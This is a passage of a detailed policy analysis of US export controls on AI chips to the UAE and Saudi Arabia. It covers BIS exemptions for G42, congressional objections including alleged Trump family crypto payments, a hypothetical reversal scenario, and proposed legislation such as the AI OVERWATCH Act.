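The exemption for chips applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. BIS's rules on dangerous uses and users, in part 744 of the regulations, still apply. For example, an American company would need a licence if it knew that a listed buyer wanted the chips to train models for Chinese military intelligence.

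The list gives no quantities, so G42's ceiling of 35,000 chips presumably no longer matters, and for now it can buy as many as Nvidia will sell it. This is much better for G42 than a licence, but it may not last. BIS wrote in its introduction to the rule that G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply again, and Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) noted that the rule does not define the phrase. The companies might need to incorporate in the United States, move their headquarters there or sell control to Americans, and BIS will decide which is enough.

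The binding text is stricter than the introduction. Under it, the two authorisations expire automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise, with no exception for a company that has become American. So if BIS did nothing, G42 would need licences again even if it had moved its headquarters to Texas by March. It would therefore be wise for G42 to get a written notice from BIS.

MGX's position is even weaker because BIS put its promise in the introduction rather than in the regulation itself, so a later official could drop the promise without amending the regulation. Morgan Lewis warned that MGX's transactions still need case-by-case review.

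A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy Departments, which review ordinary licence applications, have no formal part in the decision. The rule has no procedure for taking a company off the list, so BIS would remove one by amending the regulation.

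BIS has already withdrawn approvals like these from companies in a friendly country. Samsung and SK Hynix, both South Korean, had standing permission to bring American chipmaking equipment into their factories in China. In August 2025, BIS announced that it would end this permission in 120 days. Both companies later received licences for 2026, which they would need to renew each year. They kept their supply but could no longer plan several years ahead. A similar change would hurt G42, because a data centre takes years to pay for itself.

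In its July press release, BIS reported that the UAE had reaffirmed "the investment commitments in the framework", including matching investments in American data centres. The published text of the 2025 framework has no such commitment, which is a little more evidence that a longer text exists. The regulation does not make approval depend on investment, so if the UAE stopped investing, G42's exemption would continue until it expired or BIS removed it.

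### Rewriting the regulations without notice

Most federal agencies have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments, respond to them and then usually wait 30 days before the rule takes effect. Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from all of this (U.S. Code). Its only added requirement is that the president notify the Senate banking and House foreign affairs committees before amending the regulations and explain why, but it sets no minimum notice period.

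BIS relied on section 1762 for the UAE rule. The rule took effect the day BIS made it public, four days before it appeared in the Federal Register. Nobody outside the government had a formal chance to comment, and the members of Congress who object to the rule had no vote on it. BIS could reverse the rule through the same process, which it has since used to tighten its chip rules.

The November 2026 rule took effect on publication, though BIS is taking comments until January 2027. It requires licences to export AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The enforcement policy of May 2025 had not required licences for these countries. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had judged the risk of diversion there to be "higher-than-normal" (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The Commerce Secretary can now add other countries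 to this group after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also warned that it might downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion of the rule. The UAE had gained its higher status four months earlier.

The rule already narrows what the UAE received in July. Exporters everywhere now need a licence for chips they know will go into a data centre supplying "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another D:5 country. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is 12 million of BIS's performance units, or roughly 750 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. BIS put this requirement in part 744, so being on the Emirati list does not remove it. If G42 rented that much capacity to Chinese companies, Nvidia would need a licence to supply the data centre, even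 though G42 could buy chips for its other customers without one.

The rescission of the diffusion rule makes it unclear whether the July arrangement for the UAE continues, since the worldwide requirement kept the most powerful chips sent there under licence. It presumably does, because BIS's summary of the November rule does not mention the UAE and presents the new licence requirements as additions to the current ones. An exporter would still want to check the rule's exact wording before shipping.

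BIS can also suspend rules quickly. On 30 September 2025 it published a rule extending its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. After the United States and China reached a trade truce, BIS suspended the rule for one year from 10 November (Federal Register, 2025). A few days before the suspension was due to end, BIS extended it by two months, again without asking for comments (BIS, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2026). Companies that checked the ownership of all their customers to comply with the rule may have to do so again in January 2027.

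The Commerce Secretary does not always control these decisions. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff. An Emirati official who had spent a year building a good relationship with Commerce Secretary Lutnick might have found that other officials were making the decision.

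### What a buyer could do in court

A company harmed by a federal regulation can usually ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary. Section 1762 removes this right for export controls. It also removes licence holders' usual right to written notice and a chance to correct the problem before an agency withdraws a licence.

Companies can still argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers under the Act, but this is hard to prove. Commerce blacklisted Changji Esquel, a textile company in Xinjiang, in 2020 over alleged forced labour. The company sued, arguing that the Act did not allow blacklisting on human rights grounds. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against it in 2022 because the Act did not clearly forbid the blacklisting. G42 would probably have a weaker case, since keeping AI chips away from China is close to the Act's central purpose.

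A chip buyer that loses its permission might also seek compensation. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property, and the buyer might argue that its permission was property. American courts have generally rejected this argument for permits that the government could withdraw. In *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993), the government suspended and then revoked a company's permits to import semi-automatic rifles. The company lost its claim because its expected sales depended on a permission that the government always controlled. It still owned the rifles and could sell them outside the United States.

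A fishing case is a closer parallel for a company that has built a data centre. American Pelagic Fishing refitted a large trawler to catch mackerel and herring in the Atlantic, and had already obtained its permits when Congress cancelled them in 1997. A trial court awarded it about $37 million, but an appeals court overturned the award in 2004 because the company had only ever had permission to fish in those waters, not a right. G42 could similarly show that it had spent billions on buildings and power in Abu Dhabi relying on American approval, but an American court would probably not compensate it.

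The result could be different if the government had promised to bear the risk. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), federal regulators had persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising them favourable accounting treatment. Congress later abolished the treatment, and the Supreme Court held the government liable for breach of contract. None of the published documents on the Gulf deals contains a promise to compensate anyone if export rules change, and the fact that BIS can revoke a licence without notice suggests that the government has not agreed to bear that risk. A partner state could ask for a contract with such a promise, though an administration might struggle to find the legal authority, or the money, to offer one.

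### A reversal, step by step

Suppose a president who opposes the Gulf deals takes office on 20 January 2029 and appoints a Commerce Secretary who agrees. By then, BIS has renewed G42's place on the list, and Humain has licences for 100,000 chips and has received half of them. The new Secretary wants to stop sales to both companies, but not to Microsoft or Amazon.

1. On her first day she tells BIS to stop processing applications for Saudi Arabia and for MGX. She does not have to publish this or give reasons. G42 carries on buying, because it needs no licence.

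2. That week BIS writes to Nvidia and AMD suspending their licences to supply Humain. The 50,000 undelivered chips stay where they are. She could order back any already in transit, but would probably let them arrive to avoid a public quarrel over a few planeloads.

3. BIS then sends Nvidia a second letter, requiring a licence for anything it sells to G42. Under part 744 BIS can impose a requirement on a single exporter by letter, if it finds an unacceptable risk that the goods will reach a prohibited user or use. In April 2025 it told Nvidia in this way that its H20 chip needed a licence for China, and Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion. The Secretary would have to point to a risk, such as diversion to China, but G42's place on the list would not protect it.

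4. Meanwhile her lawyers draft a rule deleting G42 and Core42 from supplement no. 8. It can be very short, because everyone in the UAE who is not on the list already needs a licence. She clears it with the White House and the other departments, which may take longer than the drafting, and notifies the two congressional committees.

5. BIS publishes the rule, perhaps three or four weeks after she took office, and it takes effect the same day. She might add a grace period. The November 2026 rule allowed 30 days for certain goods already on their way, and 90 days for existing data centres with Chinese customers to get a licence.

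6. G42 applies to rejoin the list. The official who decides is the Secretary who has just removed it. It cannot use the appeal to the under secretary, which does not cover amendments to the regulations, and a lawsuit would face the obstacles above. Congress could pass a resolution against the rule, but the president would almost certainly veto it.

She would not need to move the UAE out of group A:5, which would also cut off goods for its armed forces and offend a defence partner during a dispute about something else. None of these steps alone would remove the chips that G42 had already installed. BIS could try to restrict their use or servicing, since its May 2026 permission to keep using installed chips lasted only until further notice, but American officials cannot easily switch off a data centre in Abu Dhabi. Their stronger threat is to refuse the next generation of chips. American companies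 could go on importing chips under this plan, and they would have been due to receive about four-fifths of the UAE's chips if the reported draft of the 2025 deal is a guide.

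## What members of Congress object to, and the replies

Four days after the two governments announced the UAE deal, eight Democratic senators asked the administration to reconsider both Gulf deals. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio on 19 May 2025, they argued that the chips might help China's military, that the deals would draw AI data centres out of the United States, that the terms lacked safeguards, and that Trump's family was making money from Gulf buyers (Senate Democrats, 2025). The signatories included Chuck Schumer, the party's leader in the Senate, and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, which oversees export controls.

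Later critics have mostly developed the same objections, but with a different emphasis. The 2025 letter mentioned the Trump family's finances in one sentence near the end. They became the main charge in early 2026, after the Wall Street Journal reported that an Emirati royal had secretly bought almost half of a family company.

### Chips and computing power reaching China

China's military could use the chips without smuggling them, by renting computing power in a Gulf data centre. The senators warned that it might train models there and use them against American troops. They noted that both Gulf states had worked with Huawei, held joint exercises with the Chinese military and built relationships with its universities.

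The evidence is strongest for G42. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, a staff report that Warren released in June 2026, collects press reports of G42's dealings with Huawei and the Beijing Genomics Institute. G42 promised to sell its Chinese investments, but another Abu Dhabi firm took over its China fund, and the staff suspect an attempt to hide the ties. American intelligence officials also reportedly found that technology from G42 had helped China improve its missiles. Warren's staff call that technology American, but the headline of the Financial Times story they cite calls it Emirati. The difference matters for judging whether American chips are safe with G42.

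All of this concerns G42's past. The Democrats have not identified any chip supplied under the 2025 deal that reached China, though few had been delivered by the time they wrote.

Some officials in the Trump administration have shared the worry. In 2025 they held up sales to Sheikh Tahnoon's company because they feared Chinese access, according to Middle East Eye, citing the Wall Street Journal. Career staff at the Commerce Department then warned against the July 2026 easing, according to three former officials and two other people cited in Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access*.

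Warren raised the staff warnings in a letter to Lutnick on 5 August, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published. She also pointed out that the UAE belongs to none of the four regimes through which governments coordinate export controls, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Every other country in group A:5 belongs to at least one. She asked whether the department had analysed the risk before the upgrade and requested copies of any analysis.

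The administration mainly replies that American companies will run most of the data centres and that the UAE has promised to protect the technology. Lutnick spoke of "strong security guarantees", according to The Hill's *Trump walks ‘geopolitical tightrope’ in AI race*. Officials also see the sales as a way to keep China out. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the deals would "help lock in the American tech stack in the region", as quoted in The National's *Trump AI diplomacy* (2025).

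These replies work better for Microsoft's data centres than for the chips that G42 buys itself. Emirati officials have answered concerns about G42 more specifically, indicating that it plans to become an American company with mostly American owners, according to The Jerusalem Post, citing the Wall Street Journal. That would put G42 more firmly under American law, but it is still a plan.

The administration argues that the UAE earned the July upgrade. BIS cited decades of joint work against Iran and its allies, and the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, according to the Reuters report *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). Emirati officials had approached the White House directly after the war began, citing India as a precedent because it gained trade benefits after becoming a major defence partner in 2016. But India had joined three of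 the four regimes before BIS moved it to A:5 in 2018, so the comparison partly supports Warren. Help in a war is a reason to reward an ally, but it is weak evidence that G42 can keep chips from China.

BIS has since partly addressed the senators' point about rented computing power with its November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies. However, the immediate cause of the rule seems to have been the Nvidia scandal. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

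### Moving AI capacity abroad

The senators also argued that the United States had no chips to spare. Nvidia had warned that its Blackwell processors were backlogged until the end of 2025, so filling Gulf orders would probably push American start-ups further down the queue. In the longer term, the senators feared that companies would build wherever governments offered the most, which they called "a game the Saudis and Emiratis are eager to play".

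The worry about the queue was overstated for 2025, when BIS issued licences for far fewer chips than the millions the senators wrote of. The worry could still prove right later, since G42's current exemption has no published ceiling.

On the longer-term worry, the White House can point to the UAE's promise to match each gigawatt in Abu Dhabi with another in the United States. The senators doubted Gulf promises in general, writing that Trump had secured only a few hundred billion dollars on a trip that was supposed to bring trillions, and that even that figure was reportedly inflated. A year later, *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) still found it unclear what the United States had received for relaxing its controls.

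The two sides also disagree about whether data centres in the Gulf count as American capacity. Anna Kelly, a White House spokeswoman, said the UAE deal would help ensure that the world builds AI with American chips and uses American models. On that view, a Microsoft data centre in Abu Dhabi strengthens the United States even though it is abroad. The senators thought the deals would help the Gulf states rival the United States in computing infrastructure, and host governments do control the land, power supply and permits. The Iranian attacks of March 2026 gave the senators another argument, because American ownership did not protect Amazon's data centres in the UAE.

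### Terms that outsiders cannot check

In August 2026 two House Democrats, Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, asked Lutnick for the text of any agreement with the UAE on export controls or diversion (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026). They also asked which departments had approved the July upgrade and how the UAE had changed its conduct towards China to justify it. They set a deadline of 2 September. Their letter wrongly treats groups D:3 and D:4 as subject to arms embargoes, when BIS uses D:5 for that. In fact, the State Department had approved a $1.4 billion arms sale to the UAE in May 2025.

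The request is hard to fault. People outside the two governments can't tell whether the UAE is keeping its promises if they haven't read them. Nor can Congress tell whether the administration has reserved the right to stop shipments for particular breaches or would have to work out a response after a breach.

The administration replies that the promises exist and are strong, and has pointed to "stringent measures to prevent diversion", as quoted by The Cipher Brief. BIS can also enforce its conditions through licences and can let G42's exemption lapse in April 2027. But only the executive branch holds these powers, and the critics do not trust this administration to use them. The administration did not respond in the first days to requests for comment on the Saudi deal, according to Export Compliance Daily's *More Democratic Lawmakers Criticize US AI Deals With UAE, Saudis*.

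Democrats have not used all their legal tools. Meeks, as the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, could have used the Case-Zablocki Act to demand the text from the Secretary of State. He instead wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick without invoking the Act, so Lutnick could treat the letter as an ordinary request.

In July 2026, Warren used a statutory power to demand information on chip controls concerning China, according to Senate Banking Democrats' *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). Her August questions about the UAE were only a request.

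### Payments to the Trump family's crypto company

Trump, his sons and the family of Steve Witkoff launched World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company, in 2024. Witkoff later became Trump's special envoy to the Middle East. Critics of the chip deals point to two transactions between the company and Emirati investors.

World Liberty announced one of them itself in May 2025. MGX, the state-backed Abu Dhabi investor that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, was buying a $2 billion stake in the crypto exchange Binance and paying in USD1, World Liberty's stablecoin, a digital token designed to stay worth one dollar. The $2 billion went to Binance, but World Liberty gained because a stablecoin's issuer earns interest on the dollars it holds to back the tokens. Warren's staff cite a Bloomberg estimate that a 4 percent yield would bring in $80 million a year, about $30 million of it due to the Trump family.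 That income lasts only while someone holds the tokens, and Binance still had them in July 2025.

The other transaction is known mainly through press reports. In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed, four days before Trump's inauguration, to buy 49 percent of World Liberty for $500 million. Eric Trump signed the agreement. The buyer paid half up front, with $187 million going to Trump family entities and at least $31 million to entities tied to the Witkoffs, according to The Block's *Senate Democrats urge Republicans to hold hearings on Trump family crypto ties* (2026). Warren's staff add that G42's chief executive and general counsel later joined World Liberty's board.

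Trump's financial disclosures are consistent with the sale but don't name the buyer. They show about $1.4 billion in income from crypto ventures in the first year of his second term and list unnamed "Third Parties" as part-owners of World Liberty, according to *Wyden, Senate Democratic Leaders Blast Trump Family Greed Following New Financial Disclosures* (Office of Sen. Wyden). *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (Senate Banking Democrats, 2026) puts Trump's gain from the Emirati sale at $263 million. This is more than the family's reported first payment, so Warren may be including a later instalment.

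Nobody has published evidence that these payments influenced the chip decisions. The Democrats' own wording varies on this point:

- In their June 2026 request to five Republican committee chairs for hearings, Senate Democrats (2026) wanted Congress to investigate "whether it influenced" later policy.
- Warren's staff wrote that the administration's decisions "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme.
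- The sponsors of a February 2026 resolution, Warren, Van Hollen and colleagues (2026), in *S. Res. 598*, treated it as established, and wrote of "the serious corruption underlying those decisions".

Trump has said he did not know about the $500 million investment and is not involved in World Liberty's daily business. After the MGX transaction, the White House said that Trump's children manage his assets in a trust and that "there are no conflicts of interest", as quoted in Axios' *Congress erupts over Trump's billion-dollar crypto deal* (2025). The White House and the company still denied any conflict in November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026). Kessler told a House committee in July that he had not discussed export rules for the UAE with World Liberty or the president's family, but he did not say whether Lutnick had.

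These denials concern knowledge and motive, not whether the reported sale took place. The trust is a weak defence because Eric Trump, one of the children, signed the sale himself.

The timing somewhat supports the suspicion. According to the resolution's sponsors, Sheikh Tahnoon met Trump and Witkoff repeatedly after the sale while he was asking for chips. In July 2026, BIS singled out MGX for favourable review.

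The best evidence on the other side comes from Saudi Arabia. The Commerce Department authorised the same number of chips for Humain as for G42, on the same day, and the Democrats allege no similar Saudi stake in World Liberty. Trump's officials also stopped enforcing the diffusion rule for most of the world, so they probably wanted to sell more chips in the Gulf anyway. The UAE pulled ahead of Saudi Arabia only in July 2026, possibly because of its part in the Iran war.

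Warren's staff list ten actions that benefited the UAE after the sale, but not all of them support their case. One that does not is G42's own announcement that it was taking part in a State Department programme.

### Who objects

Only Democrats signed the letters and the resolution. The four sponsors of S. Res. 598 asked the Senate to condemn the UAE chip sales and call for their reversal. The Senate referred it to the Banking Committee, which had a Republican chair, and it would have had no legal force even if passed. Republicans also controlled the hearings that Democrats asked for in June. That will change in January 2027, when Richard Blumenthal, one of the five senators who made the request, is due to chair the Senate's investigations subcommittee, according to his office's *Blumenthal Sends Warning to Targets of Investigations into Crypto Corruption, Immigration Abuses* (2026).

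Some Republicans have had doubts about the Emirati side, particularly before Trump made the deal. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, then the Republican chair of the House select committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider blacklisting G42. His successor, John Moolenaar, warned in May 2025 that Gulf deals made before BIS had a new chip rule would give China an opening. But Speaker Johnson praised the partnership with the UAE in March 2026, and none of these Republicans joined the Democrats' calls to reverse the deal.

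Congress divides much less along party lines over sales to China. Warren has sponsored chip bills with the Republican senators Jim Banks and Tom Cotton, including the AI OVERWATCH Act. Before Lutnick's confirmation hearing, she and the Republican Josh Hawley pressed him to strengthen export controls. Warren's office calls the UAE a "country of concern" in its summaries of some of these bills, but the bills themselves apply that label only to states such as China and Russia.

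Not all the Democratic critics oppose Gulf sales in principle, either. Chris Coons, who signed the May 2025 letter, also introduced a resolution with Cotton in favour of spreading American chips to "allies and partners" while keeping the best ones from adversaries (Coons and Cotton). Both parties could probably accept chips for a partner state that had cut its ties with Huawei. They disagree about whether the UAE has done enough, and Republicans have an obvious reason not to accuse their own president of corruption. A Republican senator worried only about G42's links to China could hardly have voted for S. Res. 598, because its preamble accuses Trump of corruption.

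### Which objections better terms could meet

Better terms could address much of the objection about China. BIS could restore a cap on G42's purchases and send the results of its security audits to Congress, and the UAE could apply to join the export control regimes. The two governments could also publish a text that sets dates and amounts for the promise to match data centres. Publishing it would also address most of the complaint about secrecy, although it would come after the decision that Congress wanted to examine.

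G42 cannot answer the objection to the payments with promises about chips. Even if the company passed every audit for ten years, Warren could still argue that the UAE had bought its access. Only a step outside the chip deal could help, such as Sheikh Tahnoon's company selling its stake, or a later administration reviewing the permissions from scratch and deciding to keep them.

Objections of this sort might make a reversal more likely, because the partner state cannot remove them by behaving well. The critics' demands give this view some support. In May 2025 the senators urged the administration to reconsider and wrote that any deal should include guardrails. Nine months later, with the stake in the news, the four sponsors of S. Res. 598 wanted the decision reversed and offered no terms on which they would accept it.

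But the payments may not matter this much. Concern about China was enough to restrict chips before World Liberty existed. Warren said that Sheikh Tahnoon had been trying to get them for years without success, in a Senate speech printed in Senate Banking Democrats' *Warren, Van Hollen, Kim, and Slotkin Push for Vote on Senate Floor* (2026). The accusation also divides Congress along party lines, so it would carry little weight with a Republican successor. And some of the remedies Democrats want have nothing to do with chips. Warren ended her statement on the July rule by calling on Congress not to pass any crypto legislation that lets the president's family keep profiting.

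The payments probably raise the risk of reversal under a Democratic president, mainly for G42 and MGX. American operators in the UAE have no part in the World Liberty allegations, so a reversal might not affect them. Officials would probably publicly cite the diversion of chips to China, since export law is about security and they would not have to prove corruption. G42's clean audits would make that reason harder to defend, but might not change the decision.

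## Proposals to let Congress review chip exports

No law requires the administration to submit chip exports to Congress for review before approving them, so the Democrats' letters about the Gulf deals could not stop a shipment. Congress has had such a law for weapons since 1976, and the leading proposal for chips is modeled on it. But Congress has never blocked an arms sale by voting against it, and the chip proposal covers exports to China and a few other adversaries, not to the UAE or Saudi Arabia.

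### How Congress reviews arms sales

The Arms Export Control Act requires the administration to notify Congress before it approves a large arms sale. Congress then has 30 days to object, or 15 if the buyer is a NATO member or one of a few other close allies. The 30-day period applies to the Gulf states. To object, Congress has to pass a joint resolution of disapproval, which the president can sign or veto.

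A president who wants the sale will normally veto the resolution. Overriding the veto takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. This means 34 senators are enough to uphold the veto and let the sale proceed.

The original Act let the two chambers together block a sale without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in an immigration case that Congress could not cancel executive decisions this way, and Congress later switched to joint resolutions, which the president can veto.

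Most of the bargaining happens before the 30 days begin. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam 2026) describes a confidential process that the State Department has run since 1976. The department tells the committees about a planned sale about 20 to 40 days before the formal notice. Committee staff ask for classified briefings and look into the buyer. If the chair or senior minority member of a responsible committee places a "hold" on the sale, the department generally waits until it has settled the objection.

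Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, thinks this custom has lasted because it lets the administration avoid a public quarrel about a friendly country and gives Congress a say without a vote. But no law requires it. In February 2025 the Trump administration ignored a hold and formally notified Congress of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel. Congress's only remaining legal remedy was a joint resolution.

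The president can also skip the review by declaring an emergency. Trump did this in 2019 for sales to Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Jordan. Congress passed three resolutions against some of those sales, Trump vetoed them, and the Senate fell well short of the two-thirds majority needed to override the vetoes.

### About 300 resolutions and no blocked sale

Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval under the Act, according to Khawam, and none has blocked a sale. Congress came closest in 1986, when Ronald Reagan wanted to sell missiles to Saudi Arabia. Both chambers voted against the sale by large majorities, and Reagan vetoed the resolution. Congress's opposition led him to drop the shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the package, and the Senate then upheld his veto by a single vote.

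On 11 June 2025 the Senate voted on whether to take up two resolutions from Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. One sought to block a sale of Chinook helicopters to the UAE (S.J. Res. 54), and the other a sale of drones and other weapons to Qatar (S.J. Res. 53). The UAE vote was partly about the country's chip deal, though it officially concerned the helicopters. Both resolutions were still with the Foreign Relations Committee, but the Arms Export Control Act lets senators move to take a resolution away from the committee.

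Murphy admitted in the debate that the resolutions were "imperfect vehicles", according to the Congressional Record's *Motion to Discharge*. He and Chris Van Hollen argued that the UAE had won access to AI chips by putting $2 billion through the Trump family's stablecoin. Van Hollen also objected that the UAE was arming the Rapid Support Forces, a militia the US government had accused of genocide in Sudan. Jim Risch, an Idaho Republican, replied that the resolutions were partisan politics, and pointed out that Emirati troops had fought alongside Americans in Afghanistan and Iraq and that the UAE had normalised relations with Israel in 2020.

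Both motions failed by 39 votes to 56. No Republican voted for them, though Rand Paul voted "present". Five Democrats voted against, including Chris Coons, who had signed the letter criticising the chip deals three weeks earlier, and Andy Kim and Elissa Slotkin, who went on to sponsor S. Res. 598, the 2026 resolution condemning the UAE chip sales. The five presumably didn't want to withhold helicopters from a defence partner over a separate issue, so a vote on chips alone might have united the Democrats. Even then, the 47 members of their caucus would have needed four Republicans to pass a resolution and 20 to override a veto.

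The count of 300 failures probably understates the review's effect, since it leaves out sales that an administration shrank, delayed or never proposed because of a hold. But holds have this effect only when the administration wants to avoid a fight with Congress. A president willing to fight can sell what he likes as long as a third of one chamber supports him.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act, clause by clause

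Congress turned to the arms model for chips because of China. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip there. Later that month Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act. The rule allowing the sales followed in January 2026. According to Khawam, it would allow China nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what Chinese factories were likely to make that year. Mast's committee passed the bill on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2. The version it passed has five main parts.

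"Covered" chips are about as powerful as Nvidia's H200 or AMD's MI325X. "Restricted" chips are more powerful, such as Nvidia's best Blackwells. The restricted class also includes any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that reaches the processing thresholds for covered chips. The drafters wanted to stop chipmakers from designing chips to fall just below the export limits, as Nvidia had done with the H20.

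The Commerce Department would have to notify the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees at least 30 days before licensing covered chips for a country of concern, or 60 days during the summer recess. Congress could block the licence with a joint resolution, but would need two-thirds majorities in both chambers to override a veto.

A mandatory-denial bill would require the Commerce Department to refuse every licence to export restricted chips to a country of concern. It has no waiver, even for emergencies, so sales would be blocked without a vote.

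The bill would terminate all existing licences for covered chips to countries of concern. Commerce would have to refuse new ones until 14 days after the administration sent Congress a strategy for keeping the American lead over China. The thresholds for both classes would stay fixed for at least 24 months after that.

**Trusted companies.** American cloud providers that met security and ownership standards could send chips to countries outside the restricted list without some of the usual licences, as long as the provider kept ownership and control of the chips. The Commerce Department would also have to consider opening this programme to companies from allied countries.

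The White House disliked the bill. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, publicly agreed with a post that called it an attack on the president's authority. This objection is legally weak because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and presidents control exports only under power that Congress has delegated to them.

Congress has taken back authority over exports before. In the fiscal 1999 defence bill, it put commercial satellites under the State Department's arms controls because it feared that technology was reaching China. Presidents could not return them to the Commerce Department until Congress allowed it in the fiscal 2013 defence bill.

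Khawam cites the satellite law to show that a ban would be constitutional, but he doubts that a ban is the best policy. A ban can stay in law through inertia long after the reason for it has gone, whereas a review procedure adapts to each case. Supporters of the ban can easily answer that review alone would let Trump sell China whatever he wanted unless two thirds of Congress objected. The same inertia would benefit a partner state if the law protected its chip imports instead of banning them.

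The Senate bill, S. 4456, followed on 30 April 2026. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, led it with Elizabeth Warren, and two more senators from each party joined them, according to FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports S. 4456, says the bill would also require the Commerce Department to certify that sales to adversaries would not reduce supply for American buyers.

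In July Banks got a version of the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defence bill, and his office presented it as support for Trump's own policy. According to *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), it would extend the ban on the most advanced chips for 18 months. It would also bar blanket approvals, so exporters would need a licence for every sale of advanced chips to a country of concern.

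### What a Gulf version would need

The review would not cover chip exports to the UAE or Saudi Arabia. The House bill defines countries of concern as China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, North Korea, Iran and Cuba, plus any other country under an American arms embargo (BIS's group D:5) that the secretary of state designates. Neither Gulf state is in that group, so Congress could review chip exports to one of them only if the administration first put an arms embargo on a country that buys American Chinook helicopters.

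The clause on trusted companies could make part of the deals more durable by writing into law the licence exemption that eight American companies already have in the UAE, though Commerce would presumably still decide which companies met the standards. The clause would help American operators most in Saudi Arabia, where BIS has published no list of exempt companies. G42 and Humain would gain nothing unless Commerce opened the programme to foreign companies. The clause may not become law, since Banks's summary of the defence bill version leaves it out.

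Some Republicans wanted Congress to review exports to the UAE when Biden was president. In July 2024 Michael McCaul, then chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and John Moolenaar wrote to Biden's national security adviser about Microsoft's partnership with G42. They objected to a transfer of sensitive technology "without Congressional consultation" and asked for an intelligence assessment of G42's ties to China before the partnership moved to its second phase. Neither party seems keen to review a deal made by its own president.

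Adding two names to the list of countries would not be enough for a Gulf version, because BIS has changed how it gives permission. A workable bill would probably need five things:

- **Named countries.** If the bill relied on BIS's country groups, the administration could escape review by moving a country to another group, as it moved the UAE to A:5 in July 2026.
- **A wider trigger.** The House bill applies when Commerce approves a licence, but G42 has not needed one since July. The bill would also have to cover adding a company to the list of approved buyers, extending its end date, moving a country to a friendlier group, and telling officials not to enforce a rule.
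- **A minimum size.** The arms law applies only above certain dollar values. A threshold of, say, 10,000 Blackwell-equivalent chips a year for each buyer would have caught the 35,000 that Commerce allowed G42 and Humain in November 2025, but not a university's order.
- **The text of the deal.** The administration would have to send Congress the security and investment promises with each notice. Kamlager-Dove and Meeks had to ask Lutnick for the UAE's.
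- **Notice before withdrawal.** BIS would have to explain itself to Congress, perhaps 30 days in advance, before cutting off a buyer that had met its conditions.

Arms sales law has no equivalent to the last of these. A Gulf version that also lacked it would make the deals less durable, because G42 could lose its chips through a vote in Congress as well as a decision at BIS. If the Gulf version included it, a new president could still cut G42 off, but would need a reason that could stand up to a hearing. Review might also help the partner a little, because critics could no longer complain that the administration made the deal in secret.

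If such a law had been in force in July 2026, with the House bill's 60-day review period for the summer recess, the administration would have sent Congress the UAE rule in July, and G42's exemption could not have begun until September. Members could have questioned the Commerce staff who had warned against the rule. Warren could have forced a vote, but she would probably have lost it. If she had won, Trump would have vetoed the resolution. The UAE would therefore have received the same permission about two months later, with much more publicity.

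Congress could instead require its own approval for chip exports. The administration would then need a majority in both chambers before the chips could be exported, and the deal would fail if Congress did nothing. Presidents would not welcome such a law, but a deal that Congress had approved would be much harder for the next president to dismiss.

### Other chip bills

Members of Congress have proposed several narrower bills. Most are aimed at China, but two would affect data centres in the Gulf.

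- **GAIN AI Act.** Chipmakers would have had to serve American customers before selling to China or other countries of concern. The Senate passed it in 2025 as part of the defence bill, but negotiators dropped it after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it. It would not have put Gulf buyers behind American ones.
- **SAFE CHIPS Act.** Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Chris Coons proposed it in December 2025. For 30 months Commerce would have to refuse China, Russia, Iran and North Korea any chip better than those they could already buy. It has no direct effect on the Gulf.
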